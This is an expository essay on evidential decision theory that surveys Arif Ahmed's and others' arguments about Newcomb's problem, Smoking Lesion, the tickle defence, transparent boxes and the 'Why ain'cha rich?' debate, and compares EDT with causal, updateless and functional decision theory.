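# Evidential decision theory and updateless choice: Arif Ahmed and other evidentialists on Newcomb-like problems

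## Newcomb's problem: why evidentialists take one box

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. In most versions, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose fullest recent defence comes from the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed, uses the probability of an outcome given the news that the agent has made a certain choice. The difference hardly matters in everyday choices, but in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969, it determines which option a theory recommends.

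An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she takes. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, including that nothing she does now can change what the box contains.

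| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Spencer, in a review of the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, cites a later survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Roughly 55% of respondents favored an answer, and of those, about 40% chose one box and 60% chose two.

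### Four rules for choosing

EDT's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on choosing it. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, writes the value of an option o as

V(o) = Σ V(z) · Cr(z | o)

where z runs over the possible outcomes, V(z) is how much the agent wants each one, and Cr(z | o) is her confidence that z comes about, given that she does o. Ahmed calls this quantity news value, because it measures how glad she would be to learn that she was going to do o. Hence the one-line version in Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021): "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

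Causal decision theory (CDT) is the orthodox rival. Its rule is to choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. The formula changes in one place:

U(o) = Σ V(z) · Cr(o □→ z)

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if she were to do o, z would come about". Causalists read it by holding the past fixed, changing the act, and letting events unfold from there.

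Two newer theories come from outside this debate. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent follows the policy that looks best given the beliefs she held before she received any evidence. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each thing she might observe. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts its output.

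### The arithmetic

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and count a dollar as one unit of value. EDT's sums are:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an evidentialist leaves the thousand dollars behind. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher news value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the predictor doesn't have to be near-infallible.

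According to CDT, the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant because the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the money is already in the box. If p is the agent's confidence that the box is full, then one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

This sum relies on a principle of dominance, that you should take one option over another if it does better however the world happens to be. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also gives a second argument that some people find very compelling. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would want both boxes whether it was full or empty. You already know what you would choose with that information, so, the argument goes, you should choose it now.

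Nobody should accept dominance without restriction, though. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, that in either case she would rather have spent the week at the beach, and that she therefore shouldn't revise. This reasoning is bad because revising bears on whether she passes, but causalists and evidentialists disagree about what "bears on" means. As Weirich (2015) explains in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, causalists apply dominance whenever the states of the world are causally independent of the options, while Ahmed applies it only when they are evidentially independent. The contents of Newcomb's box are causally independent of the choice but evidentially tied to it, so an appeal to dominance assumes the causalist restriction, which is what the two sides dispute.

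### Ahmed's target, and his company

The preface to Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) opens with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition," though Ahmed goes on to defend only the claim that it is pointless. He accepts that some things cause others, but argues that beliefs about what causes what have no special part to play in rational choice. A rational chooser needs to know what her options indicate. Very often an act indicates a good outcome because it would bring that outcome about, and then evidential and causal decision theory agree. When the act is only a symptom of something good, Ahmed thinks she should count that in its favor just the same.

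One attraction of EDT is that it does not need causal beliefs, which CDT requires. Wolfgang Schwarz, a causalist philosopher who has written a series of blog posts on Ahmed's book, grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour. But simplicity matters little if a theory gives bad advice, and Ahmed argues mainly from cases. He describes most of them as schemes for extracting money from people who think causal beliefs matter.

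Other academics one-box too, and not all of them are evidentialists. A footnote in *The philosopher's paradox* lists Bar-Hillel and Margalit, Dummett, Horgan, Horwich, Price, Spohn and Vinci. In 1981, Terence Horgan argued for one-boxing using counterfactuals. If we let the past vary when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we can say that the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. Huw Price and Yang Liu pose a dilemma for causalists. If causation is partly a matter of the agent's perspective, one-boxing does cause the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. If causation is wholly objective, it is mysterious why it should determine which choice is rational.

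Wolfgang Spohn is unusual in having come to favor one-boxing while remaining a causal decision theorist. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) separates the act of taking a box from the decision that produces it, and suggests that the decision may be a common cause of the act and the prediction. On this account, an agent who has been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, influences the predictor through ordinary forward causation. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed to something one has never thought about, and that this may be the weak part of his account. Most causalists would object here, since the agent is usually described as making up her mind in front of the boxes.

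### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The popular argument for one-boxing is more direct than any of these. Against a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers receive $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000, and everyone can foresee this. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They hold that a decision theory is better if those who follow it predictably end up richer.

An old reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, which is not the rational agent's fault. Spohn gave this reply for years before it came to sound "self-pitying" to him. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always build a situation that favours a silly theory, such as one where a predictor pays only people whose rule is to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the agent's choice, not to the reasoning behind it, so anyone who predictably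 takes one box gets the reward.

Causalists have a better reply in what Ahmed calls the opportunity defence. Most two-boxers faced an empty box and made the most they could, $1,000, while most one-boxers faced a full box and passed up an extra $1,000. Ian Wells turns this into a counter-argument by comparing only agents who faced the same contents, among whom two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer.

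Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison has to control for opportunities, but he disputes what counts as an opportunity. In his essay for the 2018 collection, he counts a result as open to a deliberating agent if her confidence in it varies with what she currently intends to do. By that definition, everyone who faces a reliable but fallible predictor has the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are again richer on average. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking hard work will make them rich. That objection seems right, so Ahmed needs an argument that doesn't depend on his definition.

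His 2019 paper borrows one from the debate about free will. Harry Frankfurt devised stories meant to show that a person can be responsible for an act she could not have avoided. In the version Ahmed uses, Jones is voting in the 2008 American election, and a neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in his brain. Jones cannot decide to vote for McCain unless a certain neural pattern occurs a few seconds earlier. If the chip detects the pattern, Black steps in and makes Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, so Black does nothing and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones never had an opportunity to vote for McCain.

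Ahmed then alters the story in steps. If the chip merely watched and Black could do nothing, Jones would have his opportunity back. In the next version, Black tampers with the voting machine instead of Jones's brain, so that once the pattern appears, either button records a vote for Obama. Jones can press the McCain button, because nobody is stopping him, but he can't record a vote for McCain. The final version replaces votes with money. The "O" button pays $1,000 and the "M" button pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing "M", Black rigs the machine so that either button pays an extra $1 million.

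This last case is a Newcomb problem in which pressing "M" is one-boxing. Jones presses "O" and gets $1,000. He had an opportunity to press "M", just as he did when the machine counted votes. He had no opportunity to press "M" and miss the million, because Black blocked that combination in the same way that he blocked the vote for McCain. Jones therefore had an opportunity to get the million.

Ahmed claims to have proved that if Jones lacks the opportunity to vote for McCain in the original story, the opportunity defence fails in this one. A causalist can reply that an opportunity is whatever would have resulted had the agent chosen differently, with the past held fixed. Ahmed concedes that Jones then had no chance of the million. But by the same definition Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, since neither the chip nor Black intervened. This is a problem for a causalist who relies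 on Frankfurt's stories elsewhere, but one who doesn't can easily accept it. Ahmed himself leaves open whether to conclude that the defence fails or that Jones had the opportunity in the original story.

### Betting on the Past

A causalist can also dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy about supernatural predictors. Ahmed's case Betting on the Past removes the predictor. Alice believes that she chooses freely even though the past and the laws of nature determine her choices. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which is true if the past state of the world was enough to cause her to take Bet 2 now, and false otherwise. Weirich gives the stakes from the book, and they match those in Ahmed's draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, where the agent is called Suzie.

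| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice is certain of determinism. If she takes Bet 2, then the past was such as to make her take it, so P is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. EDT therefore values Bet 2 at $1 and Bet 1 at −$1. CDT treats P as a fact about the distant past that Alice can't influence, so it uses the same probability p for P when evaluating both bets. The expected value of Bet 1 is then 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and that of Bet 2 is p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends a bet that Alice is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. A bookie could repeat the offer and take a dollar from her each time.

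Two of the table's four outcomes can't happen, but Ahmed argues that the table isn't misleading, because CDT's own formula gives them weight. Before Alice chooses, she has some confidence that P is true, and CDT uses that same confidence in the row for Bet 1, where she would win $10 if P were true. Removing the impossible outcomes would change the theory. Rejecting determinism doesn't help either. If the laws are chancy, so that Alice's choice is only a good indication of some fact about the past, Ahmed can set stakes at which CDT favours a 3-to-1 bet on something with a 20% chance over a 1-to-3 bet on something with an 80% chance. The first bet loses an average of 20 cents per dollar staked.

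Everyone on whom Ahmed tried the case, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Even the causalists did, and they insisted that CDT must somehow agree. Schwarz dissents in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He thinks the preference owes much to how the case is worded. Read loosely, P implies that Alice will take Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1, and CDT then favours Bet 2 as well. And if the bookie settles the bets by watching what she does, her winnings depend on her act and not on the remote past. To remove both flaws, Schwarz supposes that Alice would like the world to have been in a certain state ten thousand years ago, one that, given the laws, leads to her lowering her hand, and that she also enjoys raising it. The ancient state now looks just like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. It would be good news, but she can do nothing about it, so she may as well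 raise her hand.

Schwarz calls his intuition here weak, and he is more troubled by a companion case of Ahmed's, in which CDT appears to commit the agent to denying a law of nature that she has strong evidence for. His reply shows that near-unanimous agreement in seminars is poor evidence about the cleaned-up case, but it doesn't remove the foreseeable loss. A causalist who follows him must again say that ending up poorer is no sign of having chosen badly, and this time there is no predictor to blame.

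Other causalists would rather amend causal decision theory. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, have the agent ignore any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws of nature. This removes the two impossible outcomes, so the amended theory recommends Bet 2. They intend it to still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does so in every version.

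### Three reasons for one choice

FDT and UDT also lead to one-boxing, but for a different reason than EDT. For an evidentialist, the choice matters as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, whatever explains the correlation between them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the explanation matters. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must give the same answer. An agent who follows FDT sees the prediction as depending on her decision procedure in this way, and she asks which output of that procedure would turn out best. She sees no reason to act on a correlation that doesn't depend on the procedure. She would therefore smoke in a world where a lesion caused both smoking and cancer, whereas on the textbook reading of EDT she should abstain.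 Some evidentialists reply that her knowledge of her own desires already screens off the act from the lesion.

UDT recommends one-boxing by ranking policies. In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing that tells her whether the opaque box is full, so she has only two policies to compare, one-boxing and two-boxing. By EDT's rule, applied to her beliefs beforehand, their expected values are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as for the single acts. This match depends on the box being opaque. If she can see the million before she chooses, taking one box gives her no new evidence, and the best policy and the best act can differ.

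## Smoking Lesion: whether evidentialists mistake symptoms for causes

A familiar objection to EDT is that it treats signs of bad things as if they were causes. In the standard example, Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless. Smokers get lung cancer much more often than non-smokers, but only because a lesion tends to cause both the smoking and the cancer. Among people who have the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true of people without it. Susan would get a little enjoyment from smoking and would hate to get cancer. Should she smoke?

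Almost everyone thinks Susan should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. But learning that she was going to smoke would be bad news, because most smokers have the lesion. EDT ranks options by how welcome the news of them would be, so it seems to rank abstaining above smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. Evidentialists get rich in Newcomb's problem, but a causalist can say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Smoking Lesion looks like separate evidence that evidentialists are irrational.

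### The tickle defence

Evidentialists usually reply that Susan already has any evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her. Ellery Eells developed this reply in the early 1980s, and Ahmed endorses it for realistic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

The lesion most likely makes people smoke by giving them an urge to. Susan can tell whether she has this urge before she decides whether to smoke. If she has it, she should conclude that she probably has the lesion, and if she doesn't, that she probably hasn't. Since the lesion affects her smoking only through the urge, her decision then gives her no further evidence about the lesion or her chance of cancer. In other words, the urge (the "tickle" of the defence's name) screens off the act from the lesion. Smoking is therefore no longer bad news, and under EDT she should smoke.

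To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 500 of 1,000 people feel the urge to smoke. Of those 500, 80% have the lesion and 90% smoke. Of the rest, 20% have the lesion and 10% smoke. Within each group, the lesion makes no further difference to who smokes.

| | People | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Urge, abstains | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| No urge, smokes | 50 | 10 | 20% |
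| No urge, abstains | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the lesion, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 non-smokers. Someone who knew only these totals would be right to see smoking as a bad sign. But if she also knows that she has the urge, she should look only at the first two rows, where the chance of having the lesion is 80% whether she smokes or not.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it. If a woman knows nothing about her urges, EDT values smoking at $265,800 and abstaining at $735,200. If she knows she has the urge, EDT values smoking at $207,000 and abstaining at $206,000, so she smokes.

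At these stakes, though, she may smoke under EDT only if she is at least about 99.98% sure that she has the urge. If she is 99.9% sure, she should still abstain, because abstaining would be slight evidence that she doesn't have the urge, and even a slight drop in the chance of cancer is worth more to her than smoking.

### Whether she knows what she wants

The defence assumes that the lesion acts only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she knows enough about them. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz goes through Ahmed's case for both assumptions.

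Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Susan could then know all her desires and still learn something about the lesion from having lit a cigarette. Ahmed replies that in such a case she is choosing whether to try to smoke, not whether to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz agrees with this reply.

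The assumption of self-knowledge is harder to defend. Ahmed suggests, citing Paul Horwich, that nobody could apply a decision rule without full information about her own beliefs and desires. Schwarz calls this confused, because a decision theory requires only that the agent choose the option that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without knowing what they are. The idea that people act on desires they are unaware of is also not unrealistic, since it is part of many popular psychological theories. Ahmed also suggests that Susan would learn through deliberation that she wanted to smoke, as she settled on smoking. Schwarz answers that this comes too late. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

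Ahmed has a fallback argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT recommends that Susan abstain, that she knows smoking is the worse news, and that she knows this will be her reason if she abstains. Abstaining would then show only that she is the sort of person who acts on news value, and would give her no evidence about the lesion. But then smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

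Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession later in their paper. If Susan lived among people who all followed EDT, none of them would smoke, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do, and be ignorant of her own desires. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused", that the tickle defence handles it, and that philosophers should abandon the problem.

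Schwarz's own version, Smoking Lesion 2, avoids both arguments. The lesion causes a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. In a population of perfect evidentialists, people with the lesion would therefore smoke and people without it would abstain, so smoking and the lesion would still be correlated. The agent lacks the lesion but doesn't know it, so abstaining would be excellent news. She should abstain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT.

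Schwarz isn't fully convinced that this story is coherent. The agent must be unable to tell whether she has an overwhelming desire, which is much stranger than being unaware of a mild one. But Schwarz thinks even an unrealistic case can count against EDT, as long as we can coherently imagine it and EDT's advice is clearly bad. The tickle defence can't rule out such cases, because it covers only agents who know what they want.

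### Why Ahmed still takes one box

Some evidentialists thought the defence also settled Newcomb's problem in favour of two-boxing. According to Eells, the predictor bases the forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, which also lead to her choice. If she knows them, she can work out before choosing what the predictor probably foresaw. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the opaque box contains, so under EDT she should take both boxes. Huw Price also tried to reconcile EDT with two-boxing in a 1986 paper.

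*Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises a difficulty for Eells's wider claim that EDT and CDT would then always agree. It grants that deliberation might remove every evidential link that doesn't rest on a causal one, but denies that the agent would always end up choosing the right act. That agreement follows only where the rational act is dominant, and in some Newcomb-like problems it isn't.

In the 2018 collection, José Luis Bermúdez takes a similar position to Eells. Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that Bermúdez thinks the agent in realistic cases can get all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses, so EDT and CDT always recommend the same choice. Gallow expects readers to find this surprising, because elections look like real Newcomb problems. Your voting is evidence that people like you are voting too, although your own vote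 is very unlikely to change the result.

Ahmed wants to keep both the tickle defence and one-boxing. The two are compatible if the hidden cause works differently in the two problems. A realistic lesion acts on what Susan wants, before she starts to reason. But in Newcomb's problem everyone wants the money and knows it, and some still take one box while others take both. Knowing that she wants money doesn't tell the agent whether she is the kind of person who takes one box, so her choice is still evidence about the prediction. If the predictor used only a questionnaire about beliefs and desires, and the agent knew her own answers, the defence would apply and an evidentialist should take both boxes.

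Ahmed treats the Prisoners' Dilemma the same way. Alice and Bob each choose whether to take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000. If they reason alike, and don't just want the same things, Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, however well she knows her own desires. As in Newcomb's problem, she should leave the $1,000 if she is more than 50.05% confident that Bob's choice will match hers. Ahmed thinks versions of this case are the only realistic Newcomb problems.

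Ahmed also rejects a more general argument for two-boxing. Frank Ramsey held that a rational agent who is still deliberating must not treat her possible acts as evidence about anything in her past. On this view, EDT would recommend two-boxing against any predictor who has already made the forecast, but Ahmed sees no reason to exclude an agent's own acts from her evidence about the world.

### Lesions that act on reasoning

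If the lesion changed how Susan reasons, for instance by making her easier to persuade of CDT, the tickle defence would fail and EDT would imply that she should abstain. An evidentialist must then give up EDT or say that abstaining is right.

FDT still recommends smoking, even if she has no idea what she desires, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, doesn't model her decision procedure. If p is her confidence that she has the lesion, smoking is better by p × $1,000, because she doesn't treat p as depending on what her procedure recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining a causalist who can commit to a choice in advance in each problem. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the prediction, since this would make her rich, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this wouldn't make her any healthier.

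Some evidentialists think that abstaining can be right, and they have argued for it with a case called the Coin Flip Creation. Omega, a perfect predictor, tells you that it created you after flipping a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you such that you would one-box in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the coin landed tails, it made you such that you would two-box, and it left the box empty. The coin is a common cause, like the lesion, and it isn't a model of you. FDT therefore seems to recommend taking both boxes, yet everyone who takes one gets the million. Now suppose that Omega also simulates your decision and fills the box according to the result. FDT now recommends one box, but it is odd for the right choice to change when the probabilities are exactly the same as before.

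Critics of the example reply that these agents' theories don't explain how they fare. Suppose three teachers, one each for CDT, EDT and FDT-like theories, each have one child from a heads flip and one from a tails flip. In every pair, the heads child takes one box and the tails child takes two, whatever they were taught. Even the evidentialist's tails pupil takes both boxes, despite meaning to take one. By this count, no theory makes its followers richer. The reply works if the coin overrides what people conclude. But if the coin determines which theory they find convincing, all the evidentialists are heads children and all of them are rich. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* takes a similar view, concluding that evidential reasoning also wins in the medical cases and that the tickle defence doesn't apply to the standard version of those cases.

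### Managing the news

David Lewis objected in 1981 that evidentialists try to manage the news, and that their theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign of a cosmic ray, so EDT recommends taking the $1. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the ray doesn't act through her desires. But the problem arises only if she is already nearly certain that she will choose the worse option, and it is hard to see why she would be.

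Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, report Ahmed's 2021 reply to Lewis. Ahmed says that a theory can be ostrich-like in several senses, some of which fit every standard decision theory and some of which don't fit even EDT. He prefers to reserve the term for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because according to the agent's current beliefs, taking it doesn't make things any more likely to go well.

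Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, and also that one-boxing isn't ostrich-like in itself, since FDT recommends it for reasons other than managing the news. They still think Lewis was right about EDT, and they offer a new case to show it.

Captors have abducted John and flipped a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light. Should he pay?

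Paying can't affect the coin, so CDT and FDT recommend that John keep his dollar. EDT recommends paying. In 200 such abductions, half with heads and half with tails, if John never pays, red flashes 20 times in the heads cases and 180 times in the tails cases, so 90% of red flashes are followed by torture. If he always pays, the rigged device adds nine red flashes to each group, and the share falls to 189 out of 218, or 86.7%. Paying is therefore good news, because it suggests that the red light he sees may come from a device he has already rigged. That small improvement is worth a dollar or two to anyone who dreads torture. The tickle defence can't help here either, since what matters is what John chooses, not what he wants.

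The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about one's own place in the world shouldn't change one's confidence about what the world is like. John then learns from seeing red only that at least one flash is red. His confidence that he faces torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he shouldn't pay. Isaacs and Levinstein note that most philosophers reject the thesis, but they also adjust the case so that the result doesn't depend on it. A second coin flip determines which of the two flashes is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. The figures are then 90% and 86.7% on all the major views. They also replace the two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike, for readers who think that losing one's memory is itself a failure of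 rationality.

Their other caveat is that EDT would plausibly not have John pay if it included a ratifiability requirement, which allows only options that still look best once one has decided on them. Isaacs and Levinstein are skeptical of such requirements, partly because the requirements sometimes forbid every option, and they are criticizing EDT without one.

Ahmed had already accepted the general principle in his 2021 book, where he notes that EDT recommends options that "scramble their own signals of bad news" and finds this defensible. But he can't defend it here by asking "Why ain'cha rich?", because the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and payers also lose money. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who pays for false alarms so that each warning will be less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying them, since she would have just as many migraines.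 Once a warning arrives, though, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John similarly pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

John's mistake, if it is one, depends on his having seen the red light. If he had applied EDT's rule to whole policies before the first flash, as updateless EDT requires, he would have chosen not to pay. The chance of torture would have been 50% under either policy, and paying on red would have cost him $1.09 on average.

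## Transparent boxes and a blackmail letter: choosing after seeing the evidence

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so before choosing, the agent sees the $1,000 in the small box and whether the large box holds $1 million. Evidentialists take only the large box when it is opaque, but take both boxes when it is transparent. People who follow updateless or functional decision theory take only the large box in either case.

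The exact rule for filling the large box matters. In some versions, the predictor fills it if it forecasts that the agent will take one box. An agent could then resolve to take one box if the large one is empty and both if it is full. Either forecast would be wrong, so no predictor could have the excellent record that the story requires. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. The predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that she would then leave the thousand. This forecast is about her policy, and it can be correct whatever policy she has.

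### Acts and policies

Suppose the agent sees the million. Under EDT she uses probabilities conditional on everything she knows, including what she has just seen, so her choice can't be evidence about the contents of the large box. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. CDT gives the same values, and under either theory she would also take both boxes if she saw that the large one was empty.

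An agent who follows UDT compares policies instead, using the beliefs she had before she saw the boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies have the following expected values.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take it alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take it alone | take it alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
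| take both | take it alone | $10,010 |

The best policy has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under updateless EDT, the agent therefore leaves the thousand even when she can see the million.

FDT leads to the same choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent treats her reasoning on seeing a full box as a procedure that the predictor has already modelled. If that procedure led her to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have left the large box empty, leaving her with $1,000. She doesn't doubt that the million is there, but she chooses by comparing what would probably have happened under each output of the procedure.

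Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case from Derek Parfit that has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is safe, neither EDT nor CDT gives her any reason to pay. She can foresee this, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. Many people think she should pay on arrival, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask why the same people would take both boxes.

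One possible answer, which they mention, is that she would be betraying someone who saved her life. This weakens the comparison, because an agent who cares about not betraying the driver has a reason to pay under any decision theory. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he argues that a causalist needs different desires rather than a different decision theory. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, she will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave her alone.

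### The argument from riches, turned on EDT

Evidentialists defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers predictably end up richer. When the boxes are transparent, the same argument counts against evidentialists, who average $11,000 while followers of FDT average $990,010. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that the evidentialists' winnings in the original problem don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize.

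Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which evidentialists do worse than causalists. In the version Schwarz describes in *Why ain'cha rich?*, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether her bet will win. If an evidentialist hears that it will win, she compares winning $1 with winning $2 and backs the Red Sox. If she hears that it will lose, she compares losing $2 with losing $1 and also backs the Red Sox. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causalist backs the Yankees whatever she hears and gains an average of 70 cents.

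Ahmed replies that we should judge what is foreseeable by the agent's own evidence. Someone who sees that the box is empty can foresee only that taking both boxes will get her $1,000 and taking just the empty one will get her nothing. Similarly, a bettor who has heard that she will win her bet can foresee winning $2 if she bets on the Red Sox and only $1 if she bets on the Yankees. On this understanding, EDT never recommends the foreseeably worse option.

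In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer called Erica give much the same reply. Erica has played the transparent game and found her large box empty, while Fred found a million in his, left the thousand and went home richer. She says it is unfair to compare them, because people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. But she thinks it is fair to compare herself with Chloe, who took both boxes when the large one was opaque, because neither of them knew what it held.

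Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, object that the baseball case averages returns over the wrong population of acts and is subtly incoherent. It is certainly odd to tell people how their own bets will turn out. If a bettor resolves to back the Yankees on hearing "win" and the Red Sox on hearing "lose", the predictor can't tell her anything true when the Red Sox are going to win. But the transparent-box problem avoids this flaw if the predictor forecasts only the response to a full box, so evidentialists still need Ahmed's point about foreseeability.

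### Who faces the same choice?

Schwarz accepts that evidentialists don't do foreseeably worse in Ahmed's sense, but he asks why that sense should matter. Judging a decision rule by the payoff an agent can expect at the time, given her evidence and her act, means judging it by EDT's own formula, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT. The argument had seemed to need only the uncontroversial observation that one-boxers end up rich, but we can also observe that causalists end up richer in the baseball case.

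According to Schwarz, comparing people's winnings matters only if they all face the same choice. He imagines a dinner where guests known to endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those known to endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this isn't evidence for CDT. The disagreement is over what makes two choices the same.

| People face the same choice if they share | Richer when the large box is opaque | Richer when it is transparent |
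|---|---|---|
| the same information (Ahmed) | one-boxers | two-boxers |
| the same facts outside their control (causalists) | two-boxers | two-boxers |
| the same type of problem (FDT) | one-boxers | one-boxers |

Each side sorts cases in a way that makes its own theory come out ahead. Ahmed complains in a footnote that causalists can't justify comparing only people who faced boxes with the same contents without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but thinks that Ahmed can't justify sorting by information either, and that defenders of FDT have the same problem. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

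Ahmed could say that sorting cases by information is natural, since an agent can act only on what she knows. But a two-boxer in front of an opaque box also acts on what she knows, which is that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the large one alone. Schwarz's diagnosis therefore seems right. An evidentialist can still take one box because doing so is better news, but she can't expect her winnings to persuade anyone who doesn't already sort cases as she does.

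### Testing theories instead of acts

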